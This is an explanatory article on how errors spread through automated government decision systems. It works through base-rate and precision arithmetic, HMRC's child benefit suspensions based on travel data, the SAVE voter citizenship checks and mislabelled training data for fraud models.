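# How errors spread when automated systems make public decisions without expert checking

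## Automated public decisions and how their errors are counted

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or produces the finding on which an official acts. Tax and welfare agencies use such systems to calculate how much to pay people and choose whom to investigate. Insurers and lenders use them to set prices and approve or refuse applications. Governments have adopted AI for some of this work, though unevenly. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, 70% of the countries in its 2023 index had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33% to improve the design and implementation of policy. But a system can do great good or harm without AI, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, points out in *What is ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for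 automated decision-making.

Agencies automate partly because officials make mistakes too. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) list fatigue, faulty memory and racial bias among the causes, and note that the outcomes of American disability claims vary widely depending on which official handles them. A single algorithm treats like cases alike, and agencies may find it easier to repair an algorithm than to retrain a large workforce. But when many decisions share a rule, model or data source, one fault produces many wrong decisions together, which statisticians call correlated errors. The ICO gives out-of-date data as an example of a fault that can quickly affect large numbers of people.

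### "Garbage in, garbage out"

People worried about feeding bad information to computers before electronic computers existed. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* quotes him as saying that he could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas" behind the question.

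The earliest known printing of the modern phrase "garbage in, garbage out" is in an Indiana newspaper, *The Hammond Times*, of 10 November 1957. The article, which Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces, describes the US Army's computer programmers. One of them, William Mellin, explained the phrase mainly as a warning about bad programming. He said that a programmer's mistakes become the machine's mistakes, and that the machine cannot correct them because it cannot think. Nobody knows who coined the phrase. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, long believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, but the Indiana article is earlier. A 1963 news report from an American tax-processing centre was once thought to be the phrase's first appearance in print.

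In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, also quoted in Word Histories, that data-processing staff used "garbage in, garbage out" to defend themselves. He argued that a proper system should cover input, processing and output, and include controls that secure the right result. His complaint was fair, because people who use the phrase this way blame whoever supplied the data and overlook everyone else who might have noticed the error. A later version, "garbage in, gospel out", which a computing glossary lists under *GIGO*, is used to mock the opposite failing, people's excessive trust in computerised data.

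### One claim, from record to stored result

In an invented case, a part-time cleaner applies for a means-tested housing benefit. Her claim starts as a record of her rent, household and earnings, compiled partly from what she reports and partly from her employer's payroll return. Her employer has entered a month's wages in the field for weekly wages.

The agency's software applies a rule to that record that anyone whose weekly earnings exceed a set limit should be refused. (Another agency might use a statistical model at this stage.) The software shows a recommendation to refuse on the screen of an official, who reviews it and can confirm or override it. The agency then acts, in this case by refusing the claim and sending a notice. The cleaner can appeal if she understands the notice and has time to pursue an appeal. Whatever she does, the agency stores the result, which another office may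 later consult or a developer may use to train new software.

Where an error starts largely determines which check can find it. In this case, the rule was correct and the software did its arithmetic correctly, so an engineer who tested the program against its specification would pass it. Checking a payslip would reveal the mistake at once, but only if somebody asked for one. If the rule had been wrong instead, the payslip would not have helped, and somebody would have had to read the law to find the error.

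The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human involvement" to mean a person's part in making the decision, and "human intervention" to mean a review that the affected person can request afterwards. Human involvement could prevent the cleaner from being refused, but a review would start only after the refusal, when the rent may already be late.

### Four kinds of system

Data matching compares records about the same person in two or more databases to find discrepancies. Britain's tax authority did this when it compared child benefit records with travel data. A discrepancy is a reason to investigate but does not establish what happened, because one record may be out of date, the two may cover different periods, or the software may have linked records belonging to two different people.

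A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The OECD describes such a system as a series of "if-then" statements, and adds that some people would not call it AI. Its main advantage is that a lawyer who can see the conditions can compare them with the statute. Claimants may find this harder. According to a chapter on Australian welfare in *Automated States*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), the government's debt calculators produce print-outs so full of acronyms that even tribunal members have to decipher them.

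A predictive model learns from past cases to score new ones. Its developers give it old files, each with a training label (the answer attached to that case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud"), and the model finds which characteristics went with which answer. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, for instance, sorts unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed for a long time. It grew out of logistic regression, a statistical method that weights a person's characteristics to estimate a probability. Such tools do much better than random allocation, according to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute, but they still misclassify some people and do not identify why anyone is at risk. Because the score reflects how people with similar characteristics fared, it may describe a particular person poorly.

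A language model is an AI system that generates text. An agency can use one to summarise a file, answer a claimant's question or draft a decision. Unlike a benefit calculator, a language model can make up a false statement and present it as fact, an error often called "hallucination".

One agency may well run all four in a row, using a match to find a discrepancy, a model to rank it, a rule to calculate the debt and a language model to draft the letter. More sophisticated systems don't necessarily do more harm. The Australian chapter borrows a scale from the scholar Henman, in which risk is lowest when software recognises patterns, higher when it sorts people and highest when it predicts. This seems a fair rough guide to what can go wrong, but a poor guide to how much harm has followed in Australia. Robodebt, the unlawful welfare-debt scheme that the chapter calls a $1.8 billion catastrophe,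 depended on simple arithmetic with yearly incomes.

### Who decides, and who could tell that the output is wrong

Software provides decision support when an official uses its output to make a decision. In end-to-end automation, no person handles the case between application and decision. Coglianese and Lai use the common terms "in the loop" for humans when the system only points them to options and "out of the loop" when its analysis replaces their judgment.

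The boundary between automated and human decisions is much less clear in practice than on paper. When the British regulator, the ICO, looked at automated recruitment, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence in its *Meaningful human involvement* suggested otherwise. In its case study, a manager trained to review every candidate's score reads the "green" applications but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time. So a person may judge one applicant while software alone decides on another applicant to the same employer. This evidence is about hiring, but staff in a benefits office with a long queue have the same reason to skim.

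British legal protections around automated decisions depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats a system that profiles claimants to evaluate their benefit entitlement, without such involvement, as solely automated. Under the same guidance, software that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. On that reading, some rule-based systems might fall outside these protections, however many people a mistaken rule affects. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists the guidance as still out for consultation, so it may change, and a statutory code is to follow.

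Expert checking means review by someone with the knowledge, evidence, time and authority to find an output wrong and change it. It is a more useful standard than the presence of a human, which is a weak test of whether anyone will catch a mistake. All four conditions are necessary. The official who reviews the cleaner's claim may know housing law thoroughly and have full power to overrule the software, but if the screen shows only the payroll figure, that official will reasonably confirm the refusal. The result is probably the same if the payslip is in the file but the official has only two minutes for each case.

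The ICO's criteria come close to this. The ICO asks for suitably trained reviewers who consider the relevant data and have the discretion to change the decision. It rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute because they leave some decisions unchecked. Its draft requires review before the decision takes effect but does not guarantee reviewers enough time to do the job. Reviewers often lack that time. The Australian chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute describes administrators too short of time to detect the less obvious keying errors, and internal reviewers who concentrate on very basic questions such as whether the claimant has a partner. Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

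### Right flags and wrong flags

Suppose an agency uses software to flag ineligible claims. A false positive is an eligible claim that the software flags, and a false negative is an ineligible claim that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all claims that are ineligible, and precision is the share of flagged claims that are ineligible. Precision matters most to someone whose claim has been flagged, and it depends heavily on the base rate.

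Write b for the base rate, c for the share of ineligible claims that the software catches, and w for the share of eligible claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

The share of flags that are correct is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, right and wrong. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are ineligible. Its software correctly flags 80% of the ineligible claims and mistakenly flags 3% of the eligible ones.

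| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 45,400 | 954,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 16,000 divided by 45,400, or about 35%, so nearly two in three flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. This is because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1. Even a small error rate among eligible claimants produces more flags than a high success rate in detecting ineligible ones.

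The agency could still advertise this software as 97% accurate. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, which here is 16,000 plus 950,600 out of a million, or 96.7%. Most of these correct classifications are eligible people whom the software did not flag. Because 98% of people are eligible, a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* gives a similar example of an inbox in which 90% of messages are spam, where a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, repeats an example from a Google course in which a tumour classifier is 91% accurate but finds only one of nine malignant tumours.

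The same software can have a much higher or lower precision in a different population. The formula would give a precision of 87% if 20% of claims were ineligible, but only 12% if 0.5% were. So an agency that pilots a tool on claims its staff already find suspicious, and then runs it on all claims, should expect a far larger share of its flags to be wrong, even if the software works as before.

Whether 35% is good enough depends on what the agency does next. Since 2% of all claims are ineligible, a flagged claim is more than seventeen times as likely to be ineligible as one picked at random. Phoning the people flagged and asking for a payslip may be a reasonable use of staff, but stopping payment on every flag would cut off 29,400 people who qualified. The totals also don't show who those people are. One study in the Australian chapter found that a Flemish unemployment model was 2.6 times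 more likely to misclassify jobseekers born abroad as being at high risk of long-term unemployment.

These calculations require knowing whether every claim is eligible, but agencies rarely have this information. If staff investigate only the flagged claims, they can estimate precision, but they won't find the 4,000 ineligible claims that the software passed. To estimate that number, the agency has to investigate a random sample of the passed claims.

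### Wrong outcomes and wrong notices

Suppose now that the cleaner was correctly refused because she had too much in savings, but the letter gave her earnings as the reason. She may spend her appeal disproving the wages figure, and unless someone corrects it, the figure stays on her file for the next claim. An error in the outcome gives a person the wrong amount or answer, while an error in the reasons or the notice misstates why the decision was made or fails to tell the person clearly or in time. A single case can contain both, and a statistic that counts them together is easy to misread.

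The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is America's main food benefit. The federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) reviews cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's SNAP benefit. According to FNS's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 44.5% of these cases contained some error in the 2023 fiscal year, but the decision itself was inaccurate in 17%. Much of the rest came from notices and procedure: 18% of notices were inaccurate, 15% were not specific, clear or understandable, and in 7% of cases the state sent no notice. These categories overlap, so they do not add up to the total. According to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, a case with an unclear notice counts as an error even if the refusal was right.

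These figures cover all the work of state agencies, by staff and software together, so they don't measure AI on its own. Still, 17% is a high rate of wrong refusals and terminations. The notice failures matter too, because a household that gets no explanation is less able to discover that the decision was wrong. The combined rate was 23% in 2016. In 2024 it was 43.81%, with Georgia at 82.30%, according to the state table in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS).

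Most of the political attention goes to a different number, the payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments. The USDA (2026), the department that runs SNAP, announced a rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. APHSA, an association of state welfare agencies, stresses in *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) that this is not a fraud rate and that it leaves out refused applications and defective notices. Wrongly turning away an eligible family therefore does not raise it. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, objects that federal rules now penalise states for payment errors but give them no matching reward for keeping eligible people on the programme.

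## Wrong and missing records in matched databases

Data matching can produce a false finding about someone even when the software works as intended. In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, wanted to know which families drawing child benefit had moved abroad. It sent claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which looked for the same people in airline passenger data. If the data contained a departure and no return for 12 weeks or more, the Home Office put the person on a list. A parent who had come home could therefore be suspected of living abroad because the record of the return flight was missing. HMRC stopped payments to most of the people on the list and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

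Sometimes a person's record contains somebody else's data. *'Deeply troubling'*, an article from the Northern Irish news site The Detail, reports that HMRC stopped payments to Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, because it believed she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been to Spain. Nobody has explained the mistake, but earlier errors in Home Office databases had mixed up people's data with that of strangers.

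Other records were correct when entered but are now out of date. Immigrants to the United States often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration may keep listing them as noncitizens afterward.

Some events never reach a database. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving the country, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The Home Office relied mainly on passenger details that airlines send before travel. A family therefore appears to be abroad if it cancels its holiday at the last minute, or if it flies out and takes the ferry home.

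Gaps like these may do little harm until an agency reuses the data for a new purpose. Flight bookings are good evidence of who planned to fly, but not of where they live. The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

### The pilot and its payroll check

HMRC had good reason to look for payments to people who had emigrated. After it approves a claim for a newborn, it may hear nothing more from the family until the child turns 16, so such payments can continue for years. HMRC originally estimated the loss at £10 million to £30 million a year, which it considers conservative. Overpayments of child benefit from all kinds of fraud and error come to about £270 million a year, or 2% of spending.

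The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff searched the payroll records that employers file with HMRC, known as Pay As You Earn or PAYE. They looked for signs that the person had held a job in Britain during or after the supposed absence. Staff had to use judgement to allow for gaps in pay, pensions that appear alongside wages, international employers, and company directors, whose payroll entries are weaker evidence of where they live.

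The payroll check removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC kept paying those families. It opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and eventually found 61% of them ineligible, a higher share than the 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. HMRC regarded the pilot as very successful, but it had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

### What changed in the 2025 rollout

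HMRC planned to staff the national rollout with experienced officers from its tax credits work. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. A workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff made that decision in May 2025. No single senior official was in charge of the project, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks.

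The same workshop lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The pilot version had 14 questions and the new one had 73. HMRC did not test the new version, which it believes went to most of the claimants.

The other big change was unplanned. In the pilot, the Home Office had searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it searched five years. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot.

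Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payment in all of them. The Detail and the *Guardian* found that the people affected included a woman who had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and another whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. A third had supposedly failed to return from Norway, but she had never gone because the wedding she planned to attend was cancelled.

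HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, mainly because so many claimants were phoning, although complaints about child benefit had not risen. It still opened another 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total, before stopping at the end of the month.

HMRC maintains that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff decided on each suspension and considered any evidence claimants sent in. That may well be true, but the staff who suspended payments were working from a travel match, and HMRC had decided that they were not experienced enough to interpret the payroll record that might have contradicted it. They had the authority to let a payment continue, but not the knowledge and evidence that expert checking requires.

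### Why the share of ineligible claimants fell

HMRC ran the payroll check at different stages in the pilot and the rollout, which makes the two hard to compare. The National Audit Office therefore counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The figures are from April 2026.

| | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
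| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC says the figure fell from 54% to 38% because it became more lenient. Once the problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents. In late October it also brought back the payroll check, in a simplified form that tended to favour the claimant. If HMRC is right, some of the people it cleared had moved abroad.

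The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone route probably lowered the standard of evidence, but this may not fully explain why the payroll check cleared a larger share of the matches. A five-year search could also have contributed by bringing in more false absences. The two effects cannot be separated using the published figures. HMRC probably made mistakes in the other direction too, because it ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. Pearson at first ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam.

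Moving the payroll check cannot alone explain the fall, because both columns of the table include the cases the check removed. But the move did affect how many eligible families lost money while they waited. Running even the simplified check before the letters went out could have spared up to 5,327 families that loss, or about 38% of those HMRC had cleared by April.

Most of the rest would have been suspended anyway. Payroll records do not cover the self-employed, for example, so even an expert check of them would not have helped those families. Their problem was that HMRC stopped payments before making enquiries. HMRC had justified this by the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot. Another reason was that suspension would prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families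 wrongly targeted*.

### Why a longer search window matters

A hypothetical family shows what a five-year search can do. Suppose that 2% of return trips go unrecorded, that each failure is independent of the others, and that the family takes three trips a year. The family avoids a false absence only if the data contain every one of its returns, so:

chance of at least one false absence in one year = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^3 ≈ 6%

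chance of at least one false absence in five years = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 26%

If the trips are evenly spaced, they are about 17 weeks apart, so one missing return record is enough to create an apparent absence of more than 12 weeks. The data are equally reliable in both calculations, but in the second the family has fifteen chances of a missing record instead of three. A family that travelled more often would have even more.

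Real failures are correlated, which makes errors much more likely for some families. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, and that return is missing from the Home Office data every time. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). That is 90%, compared with about 60% in the rest of the rollout.

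The longer window also led HMRC to investigate claims for children who had not yet been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

It is unclear how much the extra four years contributed overall. HMRC reported that the match rate stayed about the same, which is hard to reconcile with a search period five times as long, and the 2% in the example is an assumption.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

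Newspapers reported very different numbers of families whose payments HMRC had wrongly stopped, and most of the numbers came from HMRC or ministers. These numbers can be compared using the corrected month-by-month series that Marks gave Parliament in September 2026. The percentages below are shares of all enquiries, including those still open.

| Position at | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
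|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | at least 71% | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 13,700 (58%) | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | – | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 | 100 |

Part of the confusion came from errors in HMRC's records of the exercise itself. HMRC told the committee in March 2026 that its earlier figures contained data recording errors, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). It had also undercounted the families in Northern Ireland, reporting 346 when there were about 800.

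The rest was due to timing. HMRC could clear an eligible family quickly from a payroll record or a phone call, but it did not close most of the ineligible cases until January and February. By December it had cleared thousands of families and found hardly any ineligible. The widely repeated figure that only 4.3% of claimants were fraudulent dates from when about a third of cases were still undecided, even by HMRC's own uncorrected count. Calling ineligible claimants fraudulent is also wrong, because many people simply forget to report a change.

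The best current figure is that about 14,400 families, or roughly three in five, were wrongly suspended. HMRC had expected 64% of the claimants to be ineligible, which would have meant that only about 36% were wrongly suspended.

### Savings and the second rollout

HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. About 9,300 of the families were not entitled to the benefit. But HMRC also handled more than 22,500 phone calls and paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. The compensation is a poor measure of the harm, because HMRC offered it only to people who could show financial loss or distress.

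For the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC put the payroll check back at the start and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. Those who do not reply get another month after the suspension before HMRC makes a final decision. The forms are shorter, and the Home Office now searches ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flights. HMRC leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It started with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case.

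By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the closed cases ineligible. It is too early to draw conclusions from that share, because ineligible cases took longest to close last time. The more certain improvement is that an eligible family now faces paperwork instead of a sudden loss of income, as long as the letter arrives and somebody answers it.

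Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government announced in 2024, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. On the assumptions above, a longer period would bring back the risk of false absences unless the ferry and rail data greatly reduce missed returns. If the data cut the rate of missed returns from 2% to 0.5%, the five-year chance of a false absence would drop from 26% to about 7%. HMRC promises not to open enquiries into absences that predate the claim or investigate anyone twice for the same absence.

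### Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

In the United States, stale records have caused similar trouble for voters. The Department of Homeland Security runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system agencies long used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration connected SAVE to Social Security data and let states search it in bulk, for free, to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. States have since run at least 67 million registrations through it, according to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (PBS News, 2026).

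An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune traced how SAVE can misidentify a citizen as a noncitizen. SAVE checks the Social Security record first, and that record often dates from before the person became a citizen. If it lists the person as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases. DHS holds some of the most accurate citizenship records, but it can search them only with an immigration number that voters do not give when they register. It added passport data, which are often more up to date, only after some states had already received their results. One of the officials in charge said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

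People who became citizens through their parents are especially likely to be misidentified. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* describes Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became an American as a teenager when his parents did. The agency that runs SAVE warns in a fact sheet that the system may be unable to confirm the citizenship of people like him. Denton County, Texas, sent Nel one letter asking for proof within 30 days. He had a passport but had not yet taken it to the county office when the deadline passed, and the county cancelled his registration.

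Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained results from 97 counties that had tried to verify their lists, and more than 5% of the flagged voters there proved to be citizens. That figure is a minimum, because nobody knows the status of most people who did not answer the counties' letters. In Denton County, NPR found that 14 of 84 flagged voters were proven citizens, and another 56 had lost their registrations without replying.

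In the most recent figures, Travis County, which includes Austin, investigated 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably as many as 21%, were citizens. The county had earlier said that the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97, but that number now looks too high.

Even by the higher of the Travis estimates, most of the flags there may have been right. SAVE also exposed some mistakes by election offices, including in Denton County, where staff had registered 14 people who stated on the form that they were not citizens. But noncitizens are so rare on the rolls that even a tiny rate of false matches among citizens can account for much of a list of flagged voters, as the base-rate formula implies. Seven states with a total of about 35 million voters identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, or about 0.01%, including people SAVE flagged in error.

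### Where clerks checked their own files

Missouri told county clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the results. Some clerks checked their files first. Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk, had a list of 74 people. The second person on it had a registration form with the initials of one of her staff, who had registered him at his naturalisation ceremony. Other clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The St. Louis city election board took legal advice and did not change any flagged voter's status.

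In December 2025, about 70 clerks from both parties told the speaker of the Missouri House in a letter that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. The next month, the state sent out revised lists. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's, which does not cover the city, fell from 691 to 133. The state did not explain the changes, though DHS had been adding data in the meantime. Lennon and her colleagues are a good example of expert checking because they had evidence that SAVE lacked and knew how to read it. However, they did not have clear authority to ignore the state's instruction, and some of them questioned whether the instruction was legal.

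Texas had an even better source in its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote there, and keeps copies. Votebeat, a news site that covers elections, reported that the state's election office did not compare the SAVE list with those files before sending it to the counties. The office told counties to investigate but gave them little guidance, and many just posted letters. Counties that asked the department quickly found citizens on the list. In Potter County, three of the nine people listed had proof on file. The state eventually requested the same comparison for all 2,724 names, months after some counties had begun cancelling registrations.

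### What the 98% accuracy figure measures

SAVE's official accuracy rate measures how often employees got the right answer when they checked cases by hand. It does not measure the bulk matching of voter rolls. The rate is 98%, down from 99% in 2024, and the Washington Times (2026) reported that the government had also lowered its target from 99% to 97%.

The 2% rate cannot be the error rate for bulk searches. If SAVE had given a wrong answer for 2% of the 60 million voters whom states had checked by then, it would have been wrong about 1.2 million people, yet it had flagged only about 25,000 as potential noncitizens. The rate also does not measure what share of those 25,000 were citizens. A state cannot assume that an employee has looked at each name. States check voter rolls by Social Security number, and according to a DHS privacy assessment quoted by NPR, such searches do not allow for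 the second and third steps of SAVE's usual review.

### The 2026 court rulings

On 22 June 2026 Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the overhauled SAVE system, ruling that it violated Americans' privacy rights and could lead states to remove eligible voters from their rolls. In July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because it had promised them access in an earlier settlement. DHS argued that it could not obey both orders, but Sooknanan refused to suspend hers. According to EPIC, a privacy group involved in the case, she found that DHS had created the conflict itself by settling while the challenge to SAVE was pending.

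The government appealed, but the D.C. Circuit left the block in place in an order of 4 September, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The judges split two to one, and the majority ruled against DHS because it had not properly made its argument, according to NOTUS's *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*.

Three weeks later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court lifted the block, with three justices dissenting. States can use SAVE while the case continues, but the order does not settle whether the overhaul was lawful. Because federal law stops most states from systematically purging their rolls within 90 days of an election, PBS News expected little immediate effect on November's midterms. Even while the June ruling was in force, Texas counties could keep investigating the voters on their original lists.

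## Training data that teaches a model the wrong lesson

A predictive model can misjudge a claim even when every entry in the claimant's file is correct, because it learns from an agency's past conclusions about other people. Suppose a benefits agency trains a fraud-detection model on several thousand old claims, each labelled with the agency's final conclusion. The software adjusts a formula that turns the facts of each claim, such as rent and declared earnings, into a score between 0 and 1, until claims labelled "fraud" tend to get high scores and the others low ones.

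The software learns to predict the label because its training data contains no direct record of fraud. A label can be an unreliable indicator of fraud because an official reached the wrong conclusion, because the label records something else, or because the agency never investigated the claim.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that officials mislabel a share a of honest files as fraud and a share b of fraudulent files as honest, and that they do so at random. Let p be the true probability that a claim with certain characteristics is fraudulent. Such a claim can get a fraud label in two ways. It may be fraudulent and correctly labelled, which has probability (1 − b)p, or honest and wrongly labelled, which has probability a(1 − p). Adding the two gives the probability that the model learns:

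learned probability = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + a

As long as a + b is below 1, a claim with a higher true risk still gets a higher learned probability, so the ranking of claims stays correct. If a + b equals 1, every claim gets the same score, and above 1 the ranking is reversed. Officials would have to make a very large number of errors to reach that point. An agency that only needs to decide which claims to review first can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, provided it has enough files.

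The scores themselves are less reliable. A hypothetical agency has 10,000 files, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its officials correctly label 90% of the fraudulent files and mislabel 3% of the honest ones.

| | Labelled fraud | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Of the 474 fraud labels, 294 (62%) are false. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.10, the learned probability is 0.87p + 0.03. A claim with no chance of being fraudulent gets a score of 3%, and the average score is 4.7%, although the true rate is 2%. The agency could correct the scores by subtracting 0.03 and dividing by 0.87, but only if it knew its own error rates. To find those, it would need experts to recheck a sample of files with each label.

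Wrong labels also distort the usual test of a model, in which developers hold back some labelled files and compare the model's answers with the labels. A perfect model would flag exactly the 200 fraudulent files, but only 180 of those are among the 474 files labelled as fraud, so it would appear to miss 62% of the frauds.

All this assumes that every honest claimant is equally likely to be wrongly labeled. Suppose instead that officials mislabel as fraudulent 2% of honest claimants born in the country and 6% of those born abroad, perhaps because they find foreign documents harder to read, and that they miss 10% of fraud in both groups. The model then learns a fraud probability of 5.5% for a native-born claimant whose true risk is 4%, and 6.8% for a foreign-born claimant whose true risk is 1%, so it ranks the foreign-born claimant higher. Collecting more files would not help, because the model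 would only learn the officials' mistakes more precisely. Removing birthplace from the data would help only if the model could not infer it from something else in the file, such as address history.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people make more mistakes about unusual cases. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) asked 51 people to find errors in small tables modelled on Canadian census data. The tables included valid but uncommon records, such as a woman managing construction in Yukon on $120,000 a year. Participants often marked such records as errors, and they also suspected correct entries in odd formats, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals. Technically experienced participants did this too. The study is small and did not use benefit files, but officials with the same habit would mislabel people whose circumstances look unusual.

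### Overpayments that were not fraud

Fraud is hard to establish because it depends on intent, whereas an overpayment appears in the accounts. Developers may therefore use recorded overpayments as a proxy, or stand-in, for fraud.

Overpayment and fraud are far from identical. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the 2025–26 financial year. The DWP attributes £6.8 billion to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' mistakes, so about 31% of the total came from mistakes. Overpayment is a better proxy for fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, where fraud accounts for about four-fifths of overpayments by value.

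Even these categories involve judgement. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects dishonest intent, which is a much lower standard than a conviction. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records "claimant error" even though its own records contain the right figure. The National Audit Office would call this official error. A model trained on such labels could mark people as risky when DWP itself tends to get their payments wrong.

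Overpayment is the right label if the agency only wants to correct its payments, but it misleads staff who read a high score as a sign of dishonesty. A model trained on overpayments also doesn't help people who are paid too little. DWP's officials underpaid claimants by an estimated £1.2 billion in the same year, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion through their own errors.

### Claims that nobody investigated

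An agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. Statisticians call the resulting labels selective. If the agency treats every uninvestigated claim as honest, and s is the share of similar claims that it investigates, then even with perfect investigators:

learned probability = s × p

If 2% of claims are fraudulent in each of two neighbourhoods, but the agency has investigated 30% of claims in one and 10% in the other, the model learns a risk of 0.6% for the first and 0.2% for the second. It rates the first as three times as risky because investigators checked three times the share of claims there.

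Developers can avoid this by training only on investigated claims, but that works only if investigators chose claims using the same information the model has. Suppose officials investigate young men only when something in the interview sounds odd, and one in five of those they investigate turns out to have committed fraud. The interview is not in the data, so the model learns that young men in general have a 20% risk.

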